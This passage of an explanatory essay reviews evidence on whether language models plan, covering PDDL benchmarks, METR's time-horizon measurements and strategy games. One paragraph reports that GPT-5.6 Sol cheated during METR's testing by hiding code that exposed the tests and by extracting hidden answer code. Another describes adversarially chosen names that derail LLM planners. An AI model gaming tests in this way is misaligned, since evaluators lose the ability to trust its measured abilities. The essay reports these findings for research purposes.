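They also found limits. Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, o1-preview identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily invalid plan for 54. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

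### New tasks, against the best planning programs

By 2025 the Blocksworld set was too easy, and it had been public long enough for models to have trained on it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced a much harder test. It has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some solutions run to more than a thousand steps. Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The study has since been extended to models from 2026.

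For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planners, with up to 30 minutes for each task. LAMA, a long-standing baseline, solved 204 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had won tracks of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, GPT-5 205 and DeepSeek-R1 157. The older GPT-4.1 managed 20, and GPT-3.5 none. (Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's leap mainly to training on problems that require reasoning.)

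The results by domain are more revealing than the totals:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | GPT-5, ordinary names | GPT-5, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches, with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
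| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead came mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat in a regular pattern. It beat Scorpion Maidu by 36 tasks in those two domains and trailed it by 25 in the other six. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini. With one attempt per task, Gemini's overall margin of 11 in 360 over Scorpion Maidu is too small to settle which is better. But Gemini, a general-purpose model with no tools, performed about as well as specialised programs that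 researchers had been refining for years.

The models' clearest losses were in Rovers and Miconic. Collecting the passengers one by one and taking each to the right floor always solves a Miconic task. The method is simple, but the plans can be long. The largest tasks have 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest Miconic plan had 1,438 steps. Models may lose their place, although GPT-5 did write one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. A model that doesn't correct its mistakes must get about 99.96% of its steps right to have an even chance of finishing a plan that long.

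Rovers seems to be hard for another reason. Corrêa maintains a public *leaderboard* for a different use of language models. The model writes a short program, called a heuristic, that estimates how far any state is from the goal. A conventional search then uses the heuristic to find the plan, so the model doesn't have to write hundreds of steps without a mistake. With GPT-5's heuristics, the search solved all 90 Miconic tasks but only 40 of the 90 Rovers tasks, where LAMA solved 68. Apparently, GPT-5 understood the lift in Miconic well enough but failed at writing out its journeys, while in Rovers it understood less well how to coordinate several vehicles.

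This arrangement also uses far fewer computing resources than having a model write every plan. The conventional planners in the comparison used one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and typically finished a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, and takes longer. Corrêa and colleagues say the energy use differs by orders of magnitude. The model is needed only to write the heuristic. GPT-5 proposes 25 candidates for a domain, and their results on a set of training tasks determine which one is used. The chosen heuristic then runs on an ordinary computer. GPT-5's heuristics solved 450 of 720 tasks, compared with 448 for Fast Downward Stone Soup, a strong conventional planner.

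### What happened when the names went

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. GPT-4.1's score fell from 20 tasks to none. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 41%, GPT-5's by 26%, Gemini 3 Pro's by 13% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, within three of Scorpion Maidu's total.

Two models with similar planning scores relied on names to different degrees. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 ordinary tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, but when random strings replaced the names, Gemini solved 142 and R1 solved 93. The test may therefore partly measure skill at reading unfamiliar notation, which could differ between equally good planners.

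Even when every name in a puzzle is replaced with a random string, a model may recognise the puzzle by its structure. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning, which Google lets users see. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from a grid in which something moves and pushes other things. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

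Gemini's score fell by seven tasks both on the four domains that it recognised (from 104 to 97) and on the four that it didn't (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained the high scores, the loss should have been much larger on the unrecognised domains, so this is the study's best evidence against recall. Gemini might still have drawn on its training without naming the domain in its written reasoning. But it would have had to match random strings to a familiar domain in four of the eight domains, which seems less likely than that it worked from the definitions.

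Gemini wrote considerably more reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The extra text would help a planner that had to keep looking up what k7w2 does, but it would have no obvious use if the planner were recalling plans from memory. Gemini may have failed some of the 14 lost tasks because it reached this limit.

### What recall can still explain

Defenders of the retrieval view can point out that if a model's score falls when the names are removed, the score must have depended on them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the remaining drops as confirmation that recent progress rests on world knowledge and not on symbolic search. That conclusion is natural for GPT-4.1, which lost its whole score, but poorly supported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the drop covers 14 tasks and doesn't show how the model solved the other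 231.

A drop in success does not have to come from planning either. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld and found that a model's success fell from 67.5% with none renamed to 40% with all renamed. The model always attempted a plan. It produced more actions that broke a precondition, as bad planning would, but it also produced more malformed actions, so at least part of the loss came from writing the plan down.

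*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the view that models work plans out. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to choose the most damaging new names for the terms in planning puzzles, rewarding it whenever a larger model failed to plan with the names it had proposed. A conventional solver confirmed that every renamed puzzle still had a solution. In one task, the model has to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of these puzzles with ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the names chosen to do damage. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93%, 57% and 16%. Letting R1 act one step at a time and see the results helped, but its success rate still fell from 99% to 53%.

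A program that computed plans purely from definitions would not behave like this. But a model that only recalled plans should have done much worse with the random words as well, and they barely affected R1's performance on this task. Obadinma and Zhu then asked R1 to first work out what the names that had hurt its performance stood for. It recovered most of the original meanings, and it planned well when given the puzzle in its own translation. By contrast, when Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a complete glossary for the misleading Blocksworld names in 2024, it still solved only about 10% of the problems.

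R1 could understand the puzzle and could plan, but it often failed to do both at once. Its written reasoning may show why. On another grid task, R1 used words such as "wait", which usually mark a second thought, about 34 times per problem when it coped with the names and about four times when it did not. Names that make a wrong plan sound sensible may keep a model from noticing that anything is wrong. This weakness could matter wherever an attacker can influence the labels that an agent reads, but it looks more like being misled than like being able to plan only from memory. Both models date from 2025, and in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, R1's score fell far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's even with ordinary random strings, so these scores are an uncertain guide to how newer models would cope with deliberately misleading names.

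### Shortest plans and impossible goals

Models also offer no guarantees. Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length, and they acknowledge that conventional planners are still decisively better at finding a plan and guaranteeing that it is as short as possible. A model may also return an invalid plan, or none when one exists. A railway or hospital might therefore prefer a conventional planner, or at least check the model's plans with a validator. But the lack of guarantees is weak evidence about whether models work plans out or recall them. People can't guarantee shortest plans either, yet 35 of the 39 volunteers who solved their Blocksworld problem in 2023 found a shortest plan without being asked to.

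Models may be good at finding short plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared the length of models' plans with the shortest possible. Reasoning models outperformed LAMA, a classical planning program, on complicated problems with several goals, and the length of their plans tracked the optimum almost exactly. Both results held when the researchers removed the meaningful names from the problems. A recalled stock solution would tend to be longer than necessary, because it has to work for every version of a puzzle.

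Bohnet and colleagues find some evidence for two explanations of how the model produces plans. It may simulate search in its written reasoning, or it may hold the whole network of possible moves in a kind of internal map and read the route off it. The second would be neither recall nor search as planning researchers usually understand it.

The models' failures on impossible goals are harder for their defenders to explain. A system that retrieves plans will always find something to retrieve, so it should rarely conclude that no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks among their 50, and their four models recognised them in fewer than 10% of attempts. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* reports a related weakness. Larger model size and longer written reasoning improved judgments about whether a single action was allowed and what it would change,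 but barely improved judgments about whether a state could be reached at all or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan.

These judgements require a view of the whole puzzle, and a planner that searches properly ought to be able to make them. However, the evidence comes from weaker models. The largest in the second study had 27 billion parameters, and the first included models as old as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues counts only the valid plans a model finds, so it cannot show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would correctly report that a task is impossible. Repeating the test on current models with impossible tasks mixed in would be easy and quite informative.

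### Recalled plans and recalled methods

In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a standard method from planning textbooks, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, takes at most four actions per block, and requires almost no look-ahead. That supports the retrieval view, because a long and valid Blocksworld plan may show only that a model knows the method and can follow it without error.

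Following the recipe is still more than recalling a plan. Gemini's training text cannot have contained the solution to a newly generated task with hundreds of blocks. The model has to apply the recipe to the stacks it is given and keep track of them all. When the names are random strings, it also has to work out that the recipe applies. People also use general methods when they plan, so using one doesn't mean the model isn't planning.

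Recipes are less useful in Sokoban, where boxes can be pushed but not pulled. Pushing a box into a corner can make the goal impossible, so the solver has to look ahead. Gemini solved 15 of the Sokoban tasks with ordinary names and 14 with random strings, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. These scores are what one would expect of a planner that can look ahead, but not as far as a dedicated search program.

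The results from the strongest models count heavily against the original retrieval view, in which a model finds a plan by matching its wording and then adapts it. They count much less against a weaker form, in which the model recalls general methods and applies them to new problems. Ruling out the weaker form would require domains with no published method, and Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks from domains that were already public. But the weaker form is also much less sceptical, because applying a known method to a new problem can still involve working out a plan, as it does when someone learns a method from a book and uses it to solve a new and much larger problem.

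### Newer models and puzzles in pictures

One comparison suggests how much models have improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) tested 13 models on puzzles presented as pictures, such as rotating sections of pipe until they all connect, rearranging lettered blocks by moving them into a single empty space, and untangling ropes by moving their plugs around a board. The model sees a new picture after each move. Averaged over five such puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4.2% of attempts, GPT-5.5 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra in 49.8%. People who tried an earlier version of the test scored at least 83% on every kind of task.

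Gemini 3.1 Pro rivals the best planning programs on PDDL, but it solved only 1% of the lettered-block puzzles, which are simple to state in PDDL. The most likely reason is that it couldn't see the boards accurately. It scored 19% on separate questions about similar pictures, which required no planning, while GPT-6 Astra scored 60%. Much of Astra's improvement may therefore be in perception. But all 13 models did worse at planning than at answering the questions, and Astra untangled the ropes in only 21% of its attempts.

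## Can models keep to a strategy over long tasks?

The puzzles used in planning research have complete rules, and a model can solve even long ones in a single answer. Most long work is less orderly. A programmer asked to speed up a database doesn't know at first which change will help, and finds out by making changes and measuring their effects. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measurements of how agents handle such work. It has found that the length of the tasks agents complete has increased very fast, but its measure alone doesn't show how much of that increase comes from better planning.

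### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. Until its latest revision, its suite had 228 tasks, most of them in software, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed them. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This average gives less weight to one very slow person. If three people need an hour and a fourth needs 16, the ordinary average is 4.75 hours but the geometric mean is two. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

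Agents then receive the same instructions, usually several times per task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. The time that the agent takes doesn't count. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length *t* at which the predicted probability of success is one half.

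GPT-5 provides a worked example. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. At 50% the odds are even, so their logarithm is 0. At 80% the odds are four to one, with a logarithm of 1.39. The two lengths are 2.45 doublings apart, so β is about 0.56, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Human time | 5 min | 25 min | 1 hour | 2 h 17 min | 8 hours | 40 hours |
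|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on the curve | 94% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Even with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 would have failed one in 16 tasks that take a person five minutes, but it would also have completed about a quarter of those that take a full working day.

The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) warns that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If an agent improves at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the agent is no worse at short tasks.

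The shape of the curve is also a convenient assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming problems, notes that the curve describes success rates but doesn't explain how models solve problems. The simple formula, which assumes that every step carries the same risk of failure, would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes instead of 25. On the Project Euler problems, however, a curve based on this kind of constant risk ranked the models in much the same order as METR's curve and gave similar horizons.

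### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and moved to different evaluation software. The first five rows below are new estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
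| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days.

The intervals grow because the suite was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, its few failures determine where its success curve crosses 50%. Cotra advises against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, but still considered the result much better than expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

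On 20 November 2026, METR published a new task suite, which adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on the abilities that matter most for automating AI research. According to Faisal's summary of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to about tenfold growth in a year.

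Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying several engineers to spend a week on each of many tasks would be slow and expensive. The figure of a week therefore depends partly on how well experts guess. People's guesses about long projects are known to be poor, but an error that affected all the tasks equally would distort the trend much less than the level.

### How far the figures can be trusted

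METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible function of it, the same for every model, which could bend wherever the data required but never slope downwards:

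log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

A second version also gave each task its own difficulty, so that a task could be unusually hard or easy for its length. To compare the curves, the researchers hid a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Both versions scored better than the best of METR's curves on all 12 measures.

The fitted function is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons in the flat range, the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

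Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's underlying ability score without converting it to human time, the rescaled scores almost matched METR's published horizons. So the old chart seems to track general ability at these tasks quite well, but to give the wrong number of hours in places. They also see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue for longer tasks. If it bends again somewhere above 30 hours, the new suite's horizons will have to be interpreted differently from the old ones.

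A week after METR's update, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the times people took to complete METR's tasks. METR treats these times as exact, although many rest on few attempts. It also leaves out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about five hours or about 28.

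The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on METR's chart without changing its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error equals only about four months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for a more troublesome bias, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to faster engineers. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the newest models' horizons are too low compared with those of older models. True growth would then be faster than the chart shows.

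The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. In the January revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%, though neither model had changed. Changing the evaluation software had a smaller effect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with METR's previous software on the old tasks, but the software made very little difference on the new suite. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

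Forecasts of future growth are less well supported than the record of past growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trends to the data, and all four match past results almost equally well but give very different predictions.

Some agents have also started to pass tasks by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Probing the scoring system over several submissions is a multi-step strategy, though not one that the model's users wanted. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs that involved cheating.

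### Human hours and planned steps

A long horizon is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because human time includes reading, typing, searching and waiting, and a model does some of these almost instantly. If a programmer spends seven hours learning an unfamiliar library and one hour using it, the eight-hour task becomes a one-hour task for a model that already knows the library. Another eight-hour task might consist of 200 small edits that hardly depend on one another. A chess problem that takes a good player five minutes may require more look-ahead than either. The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve is direct evidence that tasks that take people longer are not always harder for a model.

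An agent can also finish a long task by trial and correction. Suppose it doesn't know which of several repairs will fix a program, and each attempt has a 30% chance of working. If the agent can run the program's tests after every attempt, eight attempts give it a 94% chance of success (1 − 0.7⁸). It needs to recognise failure and undo the damage, but it doesn't need to plan more than one step ahead. Software is unusually well suited to this approach because tests are fast and most changes are reversible.

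*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives METR's original reason for connecting task length with planning, which is that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. That could mean that agents choose bad sequences of actions, forget what they were doing, or make too many slips. Models have become much better at avoiding slips, as the experiments with supplied plans showed, and this alone would lengthen their time horizons.

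Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that slips are not the whole explanation. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a task would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore tends to succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than succeeding 50% of the time at each. Rerunning it would turn fewer failures into successes than the 50% figure suggests. On the tasks it keeps failing, the agent might lack foresight, but it might equally lack a piece of knowledge or skill with a particular tool.

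### Whole plans and greedy steps

A more direct test of planning requires the model to submit its whole plan in advance, with no chance to correct mistakes. One benchmark does this in a virtual world modelled on a role-playing game. The model has to choose equipment good enough for a given fight, work out what materials and intermediate products the equipment needs, and write out hundreds or thousands of actions. The designers can make the task harder by adding more levels of dependency or distracting items. A simulator then runs the plan and gives partial credit for progress, which helps to distinguish a bad choice of goal from a mistake in gathering materials.

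Of the 25 models tried in this world, those trained to reason did substantially better than the others, but none reliably solved the hardest tasks. These tasks require more than putting actions in the right order, since a plan can also fail because the model miscalculated a fight. Length alone no longer makes a task impossible, given GPT-5's very long plan for the lift puzzle, and newer models might well do better here too, as they did on the PDDL puzzles.

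Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails To Plan*, offer an explanation of failure on long tasks that doesn't depend on slips or missing knowledge. They argue that an agent that reasons one step at a time acts greedily. It chooses whatever looks best at the moment and neglects consequences that arrive later. In the usual notation, a greedy agent in state *s* picks the action *a* with the highest immediate value *r*(*s*, *a*), while a planner picks the highest

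*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the state that the action leads to and *V* is the value of everything that can still be achieved from there. In the parcel example, driving the empty truck away from Leeds has no immediate value. It is worth doing only because of *V*.

Software offers more realistic cases. Suppose an agent can silence an error with a ten-minute patch or remove its cause in 40 minutes, and the patch adds five minutes to each later change. After *n* changes, the patch has taken 10 + 5*n* minutes in total. It is the better choice if there will be fewer than six changes, but after 20 it has taken 110 minutes, compared with 40 for the proper repair. An agent that looks only at the current error will choose the patch every time, and a test that ends when the error disappears will reward that choice. An agent could therefore achieve a long time horizon on such tests and still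 be greedy in a way that matters to an employer.

The argument is harder to defend if it is meant to cover all written reasoning, because a model can use its scratch pad to work out *V* by writing down what each option would lead to before choosing. The strongest reasoning models appear to do something like this on puzzles. Bohnet and colleagues found that these models' plans were close to the shortest possible, whereas always taking the most attractive next step should often lead to detours. The argument is more plausible for agents in open-ended work, where the model has to guess at later consequences instead of calculating them from stated rules, and a bad early choice may look fine for many steps.

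### When success is hard to check

If agents neglect delayed consequences, or depend on quick corrections, they should do worse where feedback is slow or unclear. METR's new suite includes a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

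The result on evaluation design is more relevant to planning. Designing an evaluation requires anticipating how models will respond and what researchers will want to learn from the answers, and a poor early decision may not show until the evaluation is in use. Judging an argument may need no plan at all. Models are also improving at the design task. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Even so, the recent models evidently produced nothing that METR wanted to use. There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a meaningful doubling time.

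The usual explanation for the gap is reinforcement learning, which is easier to apply where a computer can check success, as in coding and mathematics. That fits the reward view. But automatic checks also help an agent while it is working, because it can run the tests and try again. Giving an agent frequent expert comments during a judgement task could help separate the two explanations. If its performance rose to the level seen in coding, the agent would mainly have lacked feedback. If not, its training would be the more likely cause.

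Companies' internal data show a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam, an investor and author, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

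These ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam estimated the models' METR results from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using direct measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records are impossible or hopelessly unclear, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve above, that would reduce the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, with no change in the agent's ability. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

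Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, tested six current models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. This is one small organisation's standard, and work can fall short of it because of weak writing or poor judgement about what matters, as well as bad planning. The result is evidence against the idea that an agent that completes week-long software tasks can do a week of any professional's work, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from failing to plan.

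## Can models devise strategies when others act and conditions change?

Planning is much harder against rivals in a game, a market or a war, because they resist the planner's moves in a way that a slow database does not resist a programmer. Suppose a second haulage firm also wants the parcel and can respond to each of the first firm's moves in any of three ways. A four-step plan still contains four actions, but a complete strategy needs an instruction for every possible sequence of responses. That means one instruction for the first move, three for the second, nine for the third and 27 for the fourth, or 40 in all. A ten-step strategy needs 29,524.

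Nobody writes out complete strategies for long games. Players choose a direction, watch for signs that it is failing, and change it when they have to. A planner with an opponent looks for the action *a* with the highest

Σ P(opponent's move) × *V*(state after *a* and that move)

where the sum covers every move the opponent might make and *V* is, as before, the value of what the planner can still achieve. A player who judges positions well can therefore still lose by forecasting badly. Hidden information makes things worse, because the player is also unsure of the present state and has to spend effort finding out. A strong position may be losing its value out of sight, and the player may have to give it up.

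### A lost game of Civilization

In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had language models play the computer game Civilization VI against its built-in opponents. Each player builds up a civilisation over 300 turns or more and can win in six ways, including conquest, science, culture and diplomacy. An agent has 76 tools for giving orders and requesting information, and uses them thousands of times in a game. It sees only what it asks about, so it has to check for things a person would notice on the map without trying, such as a rival's army.

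*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a game in which the agent was close to a diplomatic victory by the middle of the game, with a trade network that dominated the map and alliances on every border. It kept to this strategy for about a hundred turns while French culture spread into every city. By the time the agent recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop the spread. After its other countermeasures failed, it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons on turn 305. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

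The agent set a workable strategy and kept to it, but it changed course too late and then guarded against the wrong kind of victory. This is one person's account of one memorable game, so it can't show how common such failures are.

The 23 games that Andrews and colleagues analysed are a better guide. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, GPT-5.4 won none of eight, and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. All three wins were science victories on the benchmark's easiest setting. The agents had written advice to check every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. At those rates, the chance of a check in any given 20-turn period ranges from 67% down to 27%. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the danger at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight the agent made no check during those last 20 turns.

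In the other 12 defeats, the agent did check. Some of those checks may have come too late, or the agent may not have known how to stop a rival who was close to winning. More frequent checks might therefore have prevented only a few defeats.

Agents also wrote down what they intended to do over the next few turns. Andrews and colleagues followed up 142 of these commitments, giving full credit for those carried out and half credit for those partly carried out. The overall score was 57.7% after ten turns and 63.4% after 20. Some of the lapses may have been good strategy. An agent may be right to call off an attack on a city that has just doubled its defences, for example, and the score doesn't distinguish a sensible change of plan from neglect. Claude had the lowest follow-through score, yet it achieved two of the three victories. But one agent neglected a commitment to check victory progress,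 which takes a single request and which no opponent could have prevented.

It is hard to say how bad three wins in 23 is, because Andrews and colleagues did not run a simple scripted player through the same tools for comparison. Each game also costs between $31 and $229 in model fees, which limits how many anyone can run. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, gets more information from each game of Civilization V by estimating the chances of victory turn by turn.

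### Forecasting an opponent

In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Its language model wrote the messages, while a separate planning component predicted what the players would do and chose Cicero's moves. The paper, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Science*, is good evidence that a system containing a language model can play strategically against people, but not that the language model can do the planning. In most later tests the language model both writes the messages and plans the moves. These tests have generally appeared as preprints or as reports by the organisations that ran them, and Wilkinson's account of the French victory is a personal blog post.

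In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get three points each, and if both defect, one each. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to maximise their total score and gave them the probability *p* that the match would end after each round.

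The right choice depends on both *p* and the opponent. One of the fixed strategies in the tournaments, Grim Trigger, cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. If matches had no maximum length, a player who always cooperated with Grim Trigger would earn an average of 3/*p* points, and one who always defected would earn 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. Cooperation is better whenever *p* is below one half. When *p* is 10%, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14. At 25%, they earn 12 and 8. At 75%, which Payne and Alloui-Cros used in one tournament, defection is better, with 5.3 points against 4.

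After each phase of a tournament, successful strategies multiplied and weak ones died out. The models almost always survived alongside ten classic strategies, and their explanations for nearly 32,000 decisions often referred to the likely length of the match and the opponent's probable strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying *p* makes memorised answers less useful. This is only partly convincing, because the textbook advice to cooperate with cooperators works well whether *p* is 10% or 25%.

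One quoted explanation also contains a mistake. Gemini chose to defect because its opponent had defected twice in three rounds and seemed likely to do so again. But the opponent was Generous Tit for Tat, which opens by cooperating and defects only in reply to a defection, so Gemini had provoked both defections itself.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a harder forecasting problem. Pairs of models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides acted at once. Leaving out three games in which a model played a copy of itself, the results were:

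| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

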